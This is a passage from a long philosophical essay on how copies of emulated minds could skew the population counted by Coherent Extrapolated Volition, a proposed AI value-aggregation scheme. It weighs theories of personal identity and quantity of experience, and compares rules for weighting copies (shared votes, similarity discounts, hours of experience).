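The programmers could drop the word "biological" and admit anyone with only one running instance. This would include Carla and exclude Dr. Evil's copies. But an enemy who disliked Carla's opinions could get her excluded by stealing her file and starting it on another machine. He could do the same to a man with a healthy body whose hospital kept a scan as a backup. Giving each such person one place in the population to share with all their copies would be safer, but the programmers would then need to know when the copies had stopped being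 one individual.

Carla could also wait for the second round, where her chances are fairly good. If 8 billion biological people admit her, each of them gives up about one part in 8 billion of their influence. They would lose far more by admitting the emulated workforce. If there were 72 billion working emulations, admitting them all would reduce the biological share from 100% to 10%. The people already included would therefore have the strongest motive to exclude others when those others made up most of the population.

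### Everyone who could exist

Alexandros, the commenter who imagined the scientist with trillions of branches, wondered why CEV should consider only humans who happen to exist. If the AI extrapolated every human who *could* exist, each possible mind would count whether or not anyone had built it, so no one would gain anything by making copies. Birth rates and the ideas that were popular when the AI started would also stop mattering.

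Dai replied that the programmers would need a definition of "human" that picks out all human minds from the space of possible minds. They might choose a prototype and call every mind within a certain distance of it human. The result would then depend on the prototype, and the programmers could get any result they liked by choosing the right one, so they might as well extrapolate only themselves.

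They could try to avoid this by using the average of all existing humans as the prototype, but Dai pointed out that the original attack would then work again. Suppose one can treat minds as points in a space and average them. With N copies of Dr. Evil and P other people, the average lies N/(N+P) of the way from the other people's average to Dr. Evil. A trillion copies would move the prototype 99.2% of the way to him.

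Alexandros suggested letting an AI learn the boundary of humanity from existing people and then counting every possible mind inside it. A trillion near-identical copies would all sit at about the same point, so they would hardly affect the boundary. But Dr. Evil could edit a few copies to have extreme traits, and these might stretch the boundary more than the trillion faithful copies would. The programmers would also have to decide how to weigh different regions inside the boundary, because there may be far more possible minds of one kind than of another, and the numbers depend on how different two minds must be to count separately.

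Another commenter noted that for every possible human mind there is one with exactly the opposite desires. These desires would cancel out unless the definition of "human" limits what humans can want, and whoever writes such a definition decides much of the outcome in advance.

Vladimir Nesov added that an AI using the volitions of people in general might have no reason to consult those now alive. They would then lose one of their main reasons for supporting the project, which was that it would take their own wishes into account.

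Yudkowsky suggested that if the volitions of living humans led to a terrible outcome, programmers could instead extrapolate an idealised generic human or an invented civilisation of genetically varied and unusually nice people. He knew that programmers might keep trying populations until they found one that suited them, which he called gerrymandering, so he allowed them about three tries. He estimated that this gave them 1.6 bits of influence over the future, the information in a choice among three options. A free choice among a thousand prototypes would give them about ten bits.

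### Cut-off dates and intentions

The programmers could instead fix the base at some date before anyone made copies. One commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* considered using the population of about 2000, but asked whether it was fair to reward the groups that had grown since 1900. Suppose two peoples each had 100 million members in 1900, and by 2000 one had tripled while the other had stayed the same size. The larger people would have three quarters of their combined weight if the programmers used the population of 2000, but only half if they used that of 1900. An earlier date would still favour whichever groups had grown before then, and the commenter saw no obvious reason why Dr. Evil's increase was less legitimate than the growth of those groups.

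Everyone who was alive in 1900 is now dead, and the AI would have no readout of their minds. Blueberry's version avoids that problem by counting only living people, but it also requires them to have been born before a date such as 2005. In Dai's 2045 scenario, that cut-off would exclude everybody under 40. It would also need a rule about the age of copies, because if a new copy of a man born in 1980 counts as born in 1980, the cut-off doesn't exclude the copy.

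Alexandros proposed a less arbitrary date, when someone first proposed CEV. Nobody could have copied themselves, or killed anyone, to influence a plan that didn't yet exist. This is a reason to choose 2004 over 1900, but someone born in 2005 who had done nothing wrong would probably still object to being excluded.

Another commenter, Gunnar_Zarncke, thought the difference was intention, because Dr. Evil increases his numbers on purpose. Jiro, also a commenter, answered that peoples have changed the numbers on purpose too, by mass murder. He gave the example of Rome, which wiped out the Carthaginians, yet nobody proposes adding a couple of million Carthaginians to the base to compensate. Zarncke replied that Rome had not been trying to influence CEV, and that societies eventually forgive old crimes because people forget them.

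Intentions are hard to prove in court, but an AI that could read an entire brain might identify them easily. Mixed motives would still be a problem. A couple may want a large family partly because they love children and partly because they want their faith to grow. Intention may show who deserves blame, but the count can be just as lopsided when nobody is to blame, as with the scientist whose trillions of branches distort the result unintentionally.

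Copying also differs from ordinary population growth in ways unrelated to motive. Children form their own opinions. If a child has a 70% chance of sharing a parent's view and a 30% chance of opposing it, the parent's side gains 0.4 of a vote on average. A faithful copy adds almost a whole vote, and it's ready as soon as a computer loads the file, while a child takes about twenty years to grow up. The difference is still one of degree, because a sect that kept 95% of its children would gain 0.9 of a vote from each.

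### Gaining share by killing

One of Dai's readers thought it would be easier for Dr. Evil to kill everyone else, or everyone who disagreed with him, than to copy himself. A faction of one billion in a population of 8 billion has 12.5% of the weight. Its share rises to 22% if every member makes one copy, or if its members instead kill half of the other 7 billion people.

Zarncke compared the base to a will that divides a fortune equally among the living heirs. An heir who kills another heir after the testator dies usually forfeits his share. If he kills before then, and the will makes no exception for murder, he still gains. Whether new children inherit depends on how the will defines an heir. The programmers would write this will, so they could add a clause excluding anyone who killed for influence.

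Such a clause would punish the killers without undoing what they had achieved. If a million members of the faction did all the killing and were excluded from the population, the remaining 999 million would still have 22% of the weight. Even if they were innocent and appalled by the killing, their opinions would count for more because people who disagreed with them were dead.

The AI would have to count the victims to restore the balance, but Yudkowsky's reasons for leaving out Szilard also apply to them. They are no longer part of the political process, and they can't complain. A project that announced in advance that it would count only the living would give an unscrupulous faction a motive to kill some of them.

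The programmers could instead list everyone alive on a fixed date and keep the names of people who died later. That would protect the victims' share only if the AI could still find out what they would have wanted. It might be able to do so from a stored scan, even if nobody ever ran the file. The list would distinguish a murdered man's backup from the trillion files in Dr. Evil's archive, because each man would have one entry. It would help less if two copies of the murdered man had lived separately for thirty years and both claimed his place.

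## When copies count as separate individuals

After thirty years apart, the two copies of the murdered man have different memories, friends and habits, and most people would call them two men. If a hospital had started both copies that morning and given them identical signals ever since, most people would be less sure that they were two men. Programmers who want a rule for both cases have to decide what they are counting.

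Someone counting copies might count persons, each with a life to lead, experiences, such as pains and pleasures, or preferences, which are what CEV pools. The choice makes little difference among ordinary people, because everybody has their own experiences and wishes, but it can make a large difference among copies. For example, someone may refuse to copy a person in agony because they think it would double the agony, but not think that the pair should have two votes on whether a valley becomes forest.

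### One person wakes as two

Suppose Dora is an emulation whose computer pauses her every night. One Monday night a technician loads her file onto two machines, and on Tuesday one woman wakes in Oslo and another in Lima. Each remembers Monday and believes she is Dora. Philosophers call this *fission*, and many of their examples involve a surgeon who transplants each half of a brain into a different body.

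The two women can't both be Dora in the ordinary sense. If the woman in Oslo is the same person as Dora, and so is the woman in Lima, then they are the same person as each other, even though one may be asleep while the other eats lunch. Choosing one of them as Dora would be arbitrary, since they woke in the same state. Some theories avoid the problem by requiring that there be only one copy. *Identity and the Copying of Minds* (Pruss, 2006) describes theories on which a person survives in another body if somebody copies their memories and personality there, destroys the old brain, and makes no other copies. On these theories, whether the woman in Oslo is Dora depends on whether somebody also made a copy in Lima.

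Derek Parfit thought that identity was not what mattered. On his view, Dora has reason to care whether somebody will carry on her memories, character and plans. One such successor would be as good as ordinary survival, and Parfit could not see how having two could be as bad as death. Suikkanen writes in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* that, on Parfit's early view, facts about identity consist in more particular psychological facts, and some questions about whether a person is the same one as before have no meaningful answer. So someone who knew everything about both successors' memories and characters would have nothing left to discover about which was Dora.

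Parfit's claim only partly helps with the count, because it concerns the relation between Dora on Monday and each woman on Tuesday. It doesn't make the women one person on Tuesday, when they can disagree, suffer separately and refuse each other's requests. It does weaken one argument for giving them a single vote, which is that Dora had one vote and only the real Dora should inherit it. The AI can't apply that rule if there is no further fact about who the real Dora is.

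Some philosophers think it matters how the successor came about. Otsuka (2017), in *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming*, agrees that it is rational to anticipate the experiences of a person produced by fission, but denies that it is rational to anticipate those of a replica. The technician started both women from a file, which looks more like replication than like dividing a brain. If so, Dora may have had no reason to anticipate either woman's experiences on Tuesday, although both women would still exist then and have opinions about the valley.

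David Lewis kept the ordinary idea of identity by holding that there were two people all along. On his account, a *stage* is a person at one moment, and a person is the largest collection of stages that are all connected to one another by whatever relation matters for survival, such as continuity of memory and character. Dora's stages on Monday are connected to those of the woman in Oslo and to those of the woman in Lima, but the two women's later stages aren't connected to each other. There are therefore two such collections, and so two people, who share every stage up to Monday night, like two bus routes that run along the same street before they part.

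### A hundred people in one chair

Lewis's view has an odd consequence if one also adds up people's welfare. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan (2015) imagine six people sharing a cherry pie. The first slice, a sixth of the pie, gives a person 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so one person eating the whole pie would get 63. Sharing equally produces 192 units and seems obviously right.

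Then one of the six mentions that doctors will divide him into a hundred people next week. On Lewis's view, a hundred people are already sitting in his chair, and all of them would enjoy the pie. If the other five give up their slices, they lose 160 units in total. The hundred gain 31 units each, or 3,100 in total, so anyone who wants the greatest total welfare should give him the whole pie. Six future copies would be enough, since six times 31 is 186. Aiming for the highest average doesn't help the other five, because average enjoyment among the 105 people rises from 32 to 60. The argument doesn't depend on any benefit after the split, because the hundred's claim to the pie rests on their all eating it now.

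If an AI running CEV counted persons in this way, Dora would have two votes on Monday. Dr. Evil could get a trillion votes by booking an appointment, without storing any copies. The count would also be circular, because once the AI is running, it may control whether the appointment takes place. If it cancels the appointment, Dr. Evil was only ever one person, so he had too many votes when the AI decided to cancel.

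Lewis's way of counting avoids this. He argued that when people ask how many persons are in a room, they count persons who share a stage at that time as one. By that method, Dora is one person on Monday and two on Tuesday. Briggs and Nolan doubt that it will help someone who wants to maximise welfare, because such a person should care about all times and not just one. Their objection is weaker against a list of members, because the programmers draw up the list for a particular moment. Counting at a time removes the votes of future copies, but Dr. Evil keeps the votes of every copy that is already running.

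Briggs and Nolan find it more promising to add up the welfare of stages instead of whole persons, so that the pie-eater's enjoyment counts once. One objection is that a life that goes from poverty to contentment seems better than the same life in reverse, though their stages are equally happy. This may be a serious problem for a theory of welfare, but it matters much less for a vote, since nobody's vote depends on whether their childhood was happier than their old age.

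Even an emulation that never copied itself could cause trouble for a count of persons in Lewis's sense. Lewis imagined Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and whose memories, ambitions and character change completely every 137 years. If two stages belong to the same person only when they lie within 137 years of each other, every 137-year stretch of his life is a different person. If time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many of these people are present at his 300th birthday party. Two ordinary guests, Bill and Ted, then count for nothing in the average, and it becomes right to make them work miserably in a mine to get Methuselah a diamond. Letting stages belong to the same person when a chain of shorter links connects them prevents this. The programmers would have to remember to include this rule, because an emulation might well live for a thousand years.

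Adding up welfare can also favour making copies who would rather have remained one person. Briggs and Nolan describe a dying patient and a machine that splits a person into two copies, each with slightly more than half the welfare that person would otherwise have had. If the figure is 51%, ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 copies, each with about a tenth of a percent of the original welfare, and raise the total by 22%.

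Philosophers disagree about how much of ordinary morality such cases threaten. Jacob Ross argued that nobody can accommodate fission without giving up basic moral intuitions. Noonan's *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* (2023) rejects this. Thornley uses fission to argue against views on which the moral importance of someone's welfare depends on facts such as whether that person already exists. On those views, what we owe people could depend on how we answer questions about personal identity. The same worry applies to votes, because Parfit and Lewis could agree on every fact about Dora's brain, memories and plans and still disagree about how many people she was on Monday. It would be strange if the programmers' preference for Lewis's view decided whether a valley became forest.

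### One pain or two

A theory of persons doesn't settle how many experiences there are. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in the same conscious state, identical down to the last atom, produce two experiences that feel exactly alike or only one experience. He calls the first view *Duplication* and the second *Unification*. He sets aside whether there are two persons, since one person might have two identical experiences at once.

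Bostrom argues for duplication partly from ethics. Suppose someone plans to copy a brain that is in severe pain. On unification, the copy adds no pain, so there seems to be no objection to making it. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely, then every possible brain state almost certainly exists somewhere, whatever anyone does. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause or prevent any pain.

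Another argument against unification is that it would prevent anyone from learning from measurements. In an infinite universe, most observers who measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation get the correct figure of about 2.7 kelvin, and a few get 3.1 because something has gone wrong. A reading of 2.7 is good evidence because far more observers get it if it is right than if it is wrong. But if unification is true, each exact experience occurs only once, however many brains have it. There would be just as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, whatever the true temperature was, so neither reading would be evidence of it.

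Unification also makes a person's consciousness depend on events in other galaxies. Bostrom imagines a brain that starts to produce experience at 10:32 pm, when it enters a state that no other brain has been in, and stops at 10:34, when it enters a sequence that some distant brain has already been through. This may be his best argument against unification, because it doesn't rely on any moral view.

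The argument from pain is easier to challenge because it infers how many experiences exist from what it would be wrong to do. Philosophers dispute whether ethics should shape theories of this kind or whether the theories should be settled first, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* has a section on the question. Bostrom answers that the claim "there are two experiences" gets part of its meaning from its practical consequences. Even if he is right, his example gives a reason not to hurt the second brain. He doesn't argue that the second brain's opinion of the valley should be counted a second time.

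### Splitting a computer in half

If copying a mind creates a second experience, it should be possible to say when the second one begins. Bostrom imagines an emulation running on a computer made of copper wires. He draws an imaginary line along the middle of every wire, which changes nothing. He then slides a thin sheet of insulation in along the line, and finally pulls the halves apart, leaving two computers running the same program.

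Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because the halves already work independently before he moves them apart. Without the insulation, a blockage in the upper half of a wire would have sent current around it through the lower half. With it, each half would respond on its own if given a different input. On this account, they count as two partly because they would respond separately, even if they always do the same thing.

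Engineers could also add the insulation gradually. Suppose they duplicate each basic component but rejoin the wires after every one. A single component is too simple to have an experience, so there is still one mind. If they lengthen the separate stretches between joins, some eventually become complex enough to produce experience by themselves. Parts of the original experience then occur twice, so the emulation might have two headaches but only one thought about breakfast.

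Alternatively, the insulation could run through the whole computer but leak, so that each signal has some chance of crossing. Bostrom thinks the entire experience might then exist twice *to a degree*. He supports this with a simpler case, a single computer whose parts each give the right output 99% of the time. A run of a thousand operations would go perfectly about once in 23,000 attempts, which raises the question of whether a perfect run carries out the program or only imitates it by luck. It carries out the program if the parts are fully reliable, and doesn't if they ignore their inputs. Bostrom finds it implausible that all experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability in between. Nor could one part of the experience vanish before the rest, because the unreliability affects all of it equally. He suggests that the quantity of experience falls smoothly with reliability, so that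 one computer might produce 0.85 of a mind, and two partly separated computers might produce somewhere between one and two minds.

A pain of quantity 0.85 would feel as intense as a pain of quantity 1, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do. People who find this baffling could say that it is indeterminate whether the program ran. Bostrom replies that the fractions could still refine a concept that was too imprecise for such cases.

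One could also conclude that the number of copies never matters. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the "Ignore-Copies" view and bases it on the premise that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined. The leaky insulation supports that premise for some computers, but not all. Even if there is no exact instant at which one becomes two, the number can be well defined afterward, as it is when a cell divides.

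Giving a vote to each stream of experience is difficult in practice because the number of streams can depend on how closely the copies are linked. Suppose a hospital runs a patient's emulation on three machines for safety and checks that they agree. On Bostrom's account, there is one stream of experience if the hospital combines their results after every computational step, but three if it compares them only once a day. Checking less often would give the patient two extra votes, even though the three emulations have the same opinions.

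### Whether identical lives add anything

People who accept duplication can still doubt that a second identical life is worth as much as the first. Dai (2009) presents a thought experiment on this point in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. A being called Omega reveals that humanity lives in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in step on separate computers. The organisation that maintains them is almost out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one running until the end of the universe, or it can gamble on a 1% chance of saving all 100, with a 99% chance of losing them all.

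On average, one copy survives either way, so someone who gives every copy its full value should be indifferent. Dai preferred to keep one copy for certain and guessed that most people would agree. He used the name "identical copy immortality" for the intuition that losing extra copies matters little as long as one continues. This intuition conflicts with the utilitarian practice of valuing each individual independently and adding up the values.

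In the comments, one reader attributed the preference to ordinary caution. Another replied that people are cautious with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last. The same reasoning applies to copies only if the hundredth copy is worth less than the first, and Dai was asking why it would be. Thirteen years later, another reader thought the gamble was obviously right because the alternative kills 99 beings for certain.

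Dai also noted that if identical copies of a person exist in other quantum branches or possible worlds, the intuition seems to imply that the person shouldn't care much about dying in this world. But most people do care, and Dai had no theory of why the intuition should apply only to copies in this world.

Another commenter imagined a cinema owner making an AI two offers. For 10 units of value, the AI can watch a film worth 100. For 1,000 units, the owner will clone the AI ten thousand times, show every clone the same film, and merge them afterwards. If each viewing counts in full, the second offer yields a net 999,000 units, compared with 90 for the first. The commenter thought a sane AI would decline the second offer. This is persuasive for a film but much less so for torture, since few people would dismiss the agony of ten thousand identical clones because they would later be merged.

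### Two people with one experience

There can also be fewer experiences than people who have them. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins whose skulls and brains are joined. Cochrane (2020) argues in *A case of shared consciousness* that they most likely share some of the very same experiences while remaining distinct subjects, though he accepts that practical tests can't show this directly. Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't, and Tatiana has tried to scrape the taste off her tongue when she wasn't eating it. If Cochrane is right, the twins may be sharing a single experience of taste that one likes and the other dislikes.

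Future minds might share much more. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, Sebo distinguishes minds that interact over a network from *combined minds*, which share mental states because they overlap or because one is built out of others. With combined minds, one has to choose whether to count mental states or the subjects who have them.

Suppose engineers connect two emulations, who have separate jobs and families, to a single simulated tooth. When it aches, they share one ache, but both lose sleep, and treating them as one patient seems unfair. But if Dora has a toothache on Monday, before she splits, counting it twice because Lewis would call her two people seems absurd. One can respect both judgments by counting mental states and considering everything the ache affects. The two emulations share the ache but not the lost sleep, the worry or the spoiled dinner. On Monday,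 the two women Dora will become share the ache and all its effects.

The same approach works fairly well for preferences. Nobody would take a vote away from one of the Hogan twins just because both taste the same ketchup, since each has her own opinion of it and of much else. But two minds that shared every belief, wish and memory would have only one set of views.

### Four pairs of copies

The table applies these distinctions to two copies of the same person. The last column covers each copy's wishes about how the world should be, excluding what it wants for itself.

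| Two copies | Persons | Streams of experience | Impersonal preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that nobody has run | None beyond the person scanned | None | One set, on record |
| Running in step | Disputed | Two on duplication, one on unification | One set |
| One hour apart | Two | Two | Almost always one set |
| Fifty years apart | Two | Two | Often two sets |

A stored file that nobody has run performs no computation, so on Bostrom's assumptions it has no experience. Someone could start a life from it, but a second copy of the file doesn't add possible lives, since anybody can load the same file twice. Schwitzgebel (2026) makes a related argument in *Strange Intelligence* that if a conscious AI can have a backup, it can almost certainly have a duplicate, because somebody can start the backup while the original is still running. A file may deserve to keep a place for someone who has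 no running instance, as a frozen patient might, but a second file of the same person doesn't need a second place. Writing a different false memory into each compressed file wouldn't change this, because nobody had the experience that the memory records.

People disagree most about copies that run in step. In a 2010 poll on LessWrong, *what value extra copies*, one respondent gave copies that never diverge a value of zero, because they are "one person, with one set of thoughts". Another saw little value in copies in step but would have loved to have copies who did different things, to find out whether they themselves could have been a good composer or writer. Bostrom's arguments are a good reason to protect both copies from pain but a poor reason to give them two votes on an impersonal question, because the AI has only one volition to extrapolate, and extrapolating it a second time gives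 the same answer.

Computer hardware may also make the copies hard to count. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that the clusters of chips that run language models often interweave the calculations for many conversations. If one such calculation would be conscious when run alone, it is unclear what follows for many mixed together. Emulations running in step could be even harder to count. If two emulations were about to do the same calculation, an efficient operator might do it once and send the result to both. The computer would then be doing the work of only one emulation, though the two would still diverge if they received different inputs, which was part of Bostrom's test for two minds.

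**One hour apart.** Once the copies have had different conversations, even unification allows for two experiences, since it merges only those that are exactly alike. A tiny difference is enough, so on that view Dr. Evil's precaution of giving each copy something unique to experience made sense. The copies can also be harmed separately, and Schwitzgebel thinks a new duplicate seems to deserve rights similar to the original's. Otherwise a scientist who hated housework would be free to create a miserable duplicate to do it for her.

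Yet he also thinks that the duplicate's death the next day would seem much less tragic than an ordinary death, and that the loss would be greater the more the two had diverged. In an example he takes from the economist Robin Hanson, a person who can't choose a college makes a thousand duplicates to think it over. If nine hundred agree, the person takes their advice, and the duplicates cease to exist. Some might despair at this, while others might regard themselves as brief episodes in a longer life.

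Schwitzgebel reports that Dung and Register proposed in 2026 that attitudes like these could resolve some puzzles about identity, so it would matter whom a mind is concerned about as itself. He objects that a mind might be too self-sacrificing to have such concern, or might have it for a coffee mug. Self-concern also comes in degrees. Voting adds another problem, because Dr. Evil could choose copies with whatever attitude the programmers rewarded.

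Copies who separated fifty years ago may have different careers, children and religions, and leaving one out would deny somebody a say. They might still agree about everything. Schwitzgebel imagines duplicates who split twenty years ago and have led almost identical lives in parallel virtual worlds. He suggests that the death of one might still be much like an ordinary human death, because each has had their own life and relationships. A husband who loses one of them has lost his wife, even if a woman exactly like her is alive elsewhere. Two neighbours who agree about everything are still two people, and the case for calling the copies two persons likewise doesn't depend on their disagreeing.

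Nothing that happens between the first hour and the fiftieth year after copying marks when one vote should become two. If the programmers required ten years of separate life, a pair of copies would double their influence on their tenth anniversary, and anyone who expected CEV to be run could copy themselves eleven years beforehand. People with settled convictions could wait out almost any period the programmers chose, and their copies might still want the same thing afterward.

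## How much weight each copy should get

Under a waiting period, a copy goes from no vote to a full vote all at once. The programmers could instead count each copy as a fraction of a person, and perhaps raise that fraction as the copy becomes less like the others. Most of the suggested rules come from the comments on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, where readers were looking for ways to stop Dr. Evil.

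To compare the rules, suppose Elsa is an emulation with 300,000 hours of experience, or about 34 years. She copies herself until 1,000 Elsas are running on separate computers, and each spends an hour on a different task. In the first case, the AI counts them then. In the second, an operator pauses 999 of them while the last one, the traveller, spends fifty years abroad and finds a new career, new friends and some new opinions. The operator then restarts the others, and the AI counts everybody. Under the head count, the Elsas weigh 1,000 in total in both cases, including 1 for the traveller in the second.

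### Sharing one vote

Under *shared weight*, a person's copies divide the weight that the person had before, so each of k copies gets 1/k of it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) mention a rule of this kind in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They write that if biological people could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would probably change so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most clones. One possible change would make the creator of the duplicates share a vote with them. Shulman and Bostrom think that if this would be acceptable for humans, it may be acceptable for digital minds too.

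Each of the 1,000 Elsas would have a weight of 0.001. If they merged, their weights would add up to 1 again. The scientist with trillions of branches would have one vote no matter when the AI counted him, and the two halves of Zaire would each get a sixth of the pie. Because a new copy starts with its original's opinions, the balance of opinion in the population would change only when someone changed their mind, not when someone was copied.

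The rule also leaves people free to copy themselves. In *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, a LessWrong discussion of government among emulations ("ems"), a commenter warned that giving every copy a full vote would create a huge artificial restriction on legal copying. Anyone rich enough to run copies would probably still want them, so one likely outcome was a large majority of copies with no vote. Under shared weight, the authorities have less reason to restrict copying, because copying takes no influence from anyone else.

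The programmers would have to choose between two ways of dividing the vote. They could give all living Elsas equal weight, but one reckless Elsa who made a million more copies would cut every Elsa's weight to about a millionth of a vote, including the traveller's, who might never hear of it. Or they could have each Elsa divide only her own weight when she copies herself. This protects the traveller, but it makes the order of copying matter. If Elsa makes ten copies one at a time, the first gets half a vote and the last gets 1/1,024.

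Under either method, the traveller has a thousandth of a vote after fifty years of her own life. If she raises a child, the child gets a full vote, a thousand times hers. If a family of emulations starts with one member and doubles ten times, each of its 1,024 members has 1/1,024 of a vote, however different they have become.

Shared weight is hard to justify under a principle that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, *ontogeny non-discrimination*. The principle holds that two beings have the same moral status if they function alike, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence. Suppose a company designed a mind from scratch that happened to be exactly like the traveller. Shared weight would give that mind a full vote and the traveller a thousandth of one, only because they came into existence differently.

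In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a later list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. The law might limit the political power of copies that somebody mass-produced illegally, to reduce the incentive to make them. This is a reasonable defence of shared weight when the copies are new. It is harder to accept in the traveller's case, since she has broken no law, but a rule that stopped applying after fifty years wouldn't deter anyone who could wait that long.

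It is also unclear whether a copy's weight should depend on what else exists. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* proposes that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you could not tell from the inside which one you were. This supports dividing the vote equally between Elsa and a new copy, instead of giving the copy nothing. But an Elsa who has just woken up can't tell from the inside whether the operator made one copy or 999. If the criterion also applies across these two possibilities, her weight can't depend on the number of copies. One could avoid this conclusion by accepting the criterion for protection from pain but not for votes.

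A thief could use shared weight against his victim. If he stole Elsa's file and ran 999 copies, she would lose 99.9% of her influence, and if he edited them to oppose her on some question, most of her vote would go to the other side. The programmers could prevent this by making the copies share the weight of whoever made them, which would dilute the thief's vote instead of Elsa's.

They could not so easily stop people from designing new minds. Dr. Evil might have an AI invent a trillion people with different characters and memories who all support his cause. None would be a copy of anyone, so each would get a full vote. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. The programmers could make creators share their weight with every mind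 they create, but this requirement would also apply to parents. Everyone in a family of two parents and four children would then have a third of a vote, while everyone in a family of two parents and one child would have two thirds.

### Discounting similar minds

A rule based on resemblance doesn't require anyone to know who copied whom. One of Dai's readers suggested weighting people by how much they differ from the minds already scanned. He compared this to reversing PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links that point to them. The Dr. Evils would form a cluster and together count for slightly more than one vote.

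The reader gave no formula, but the following one illustrates the idea. Let s_ij be the similarity between minds i and j, from 0 for two people with nothing in common to 1 for exact duplicates. The weight of mind i is then

w_i = 1 / (sum over j of s_ij)

The sum includes the mind's similarity to itself, which is 1. A mind with no similarity to any other has a weight of 1, and two exact duplicates have a weight of 1/2 each. A group of n minds with similarity s to one another, and none to anyone outside the group, has a total weight of n / (1 + (n − 1)s), which never exceeds 1/s.

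If the 1,000 Elsas have a similarity of 0.99 on the first day, they weigh 1.01 in total, and further copies would add almost nothing. But if the similarity is 0.3, as it might be among people who share a religion and a way of life, ten people weigh 2.7 and a billion weigh about 3.3. Four people with nothing else in common would weigh 4, so they could outvote the billion on any question where they happened to agree.

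A commenter called Tiiba compared this to an election with one vote per party, in which followers of Time Cube, a crank theory of time, would have only slightly less influence than the Democrats. Another commenter, PhilGoetz, thought that weighting by difference would make insane people very influential, and that Judaism, Christianity and Islam might each count as one person. The reader who proposed the rule hoped that eccentrics would cancel one another out because they differ from ordinary people in every direction. That may work when there are many possible answers, but on a question with two sides the eccentrics could easily favor one side.

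People can also be similar without copying. JoshuaZ asked whether identical twins who grew up together would get slightly less weight than two unrelated people who grew up apart. If the twins' similarity were 0.5, each would have two thirds of a vote. Another commenter, Baughn, accepted that the AI should discount similar people, but wondered what it should do about two people on opposite sides of the world who happened to be almost identical. Under the formula, each would lose nearly half a vote.

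The formula has a worse problem if all people are slightly similar. Suppose that any two people score 0.1 because they are both human. In a population of 8 billion, everyone's sum is then about 800 million. The other 999 Elsas add so little to this sum that each Elsa weighs almost as much as a stranger, and the 1,000 Elsas together weigh almost 1,000 times as much as one stranger. Dr. Evil's trillion copies would have about 93% of the total weight. The discount works only if the programmers treat slight similarities as zero, which requires choosing a cut-off.

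The traveller has the opposite problem. Suppose that after fifty years her similarity to each of the other 999 Elsas has fallen to 0.3, and that she resembles nobody else. Her sum is 1 + 999 × 0.3, or about 301, so she has 1/301 of a vote. For her to get half a vote, her similarity to each of them would have to fall to about 0.001.

Both problems arise because every near-duplicate adds to the sum as if it were a separate person. The programmers could correct this by choosing all the weights together so that, for every mind i, the sum over j of s_ij × w_j is 1. Each duplicate then has a small weight and adds little to anyone's sum. The traveller would have a weight of 0.77 and the other 999 Elsas a combined weight of 0.78. If everyone had a background similarity of 0.1, the 1,000 Elsas on the first day would together have about the same weight as one stranger.

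But the corrected formula can produce negative weights. Suppose a moderate woman has a similarity of 0.5 to each of three people, who have a similarity of only 0.1 to one another. The three get a weight of 1.11 each and she gets −0.67, so the AI would count her wish for a forest as a reason to keep the meadow.

Whatever the formula, the programmers have to decide which features to compare. If they compare whole minds, Dr. Evil can give his copies different tastes, accents and childhood memories without changing their loyalty to his cause. One reader suggested that the AI might give special importance to approval from unlike minds, an idea borrowed from Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, in which esteem from people one likes is separate from esteem from people one doesn't. A plan that only Dr. Evils supported would then do badly, but Dr. Evil would have even more reason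 to make supporters who were unlike him in every other way.

### Counting hours of experience

Blueberry, who wanted to begin with biological people, also considered weighting each copy by how much of its life was its own. If a person had lived for 300,000 hours, a copy would count as 1/300,000 of a person for each hour of its own. Hours the copies shared would count only once.

On the first day, the 1,000 Elsas have 1,000 new hours between them, so their total weight is 1.003. If Dr. Evil made ten trillion copies and gave each one unique hour, they would count as about 33 million people (ten trillion divided by 300,000), or 0.4% of the total in a world with 8 billion others. Blueberry made an arithmetic mistake in thinking that these copies would overwhelm the Earth's population and defeat the rule. Dr. Evil would need 2.4 quadrillion copies to match everybody else. Giving an hour each to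 the trillion copies in Dai's story would take a total of 114 million years of emulated life, and they would then count as only 3.3 million people.

The rule is therefore stronger than Blueberry thought, but it needs to define when two hours count as different. Dr. Evil could show a trillion copies the same film and put a different number in the corner of each screen. If the AI ignores such small differences, it needs a way to measure how similar two hours are, which is difficult for the same reasons as measuring how similar two minds are. The rule might also give little weight to a prisoner whose days are all alike.

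The traveller's fifty years contain about 438,000 hours, so she would count as 1.46 people. If the same rule applied to everyone, a woman of 70 would have two votes and a child of ten would have 0.3. The programmers could prevent this by giving every ordinary person a weight of 1 and capping copies at 1. The traveller would then reach a full vote after 34 years apart. They could instead divide her own hours by all the hours she remembers, which would give her 0.59 after fifty years. Her weight would then approach a full vote but never reach it, because she would always share her first 34 years with the other Elsas.

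### Counting computing time

Another of Dai's readers proposed weighting people by the number of processor cycles they are likely to receive in future. The reader feared that otherwise a huge number of happy emulations running very slowly would outweigh a smaller number running at the speed of a human brain, even if nobody was trying to manipulate the count. A commenter called MugaSofer described the extreme case, in which the emulations don't run at all and everyone ends up as a frozen snapshot.

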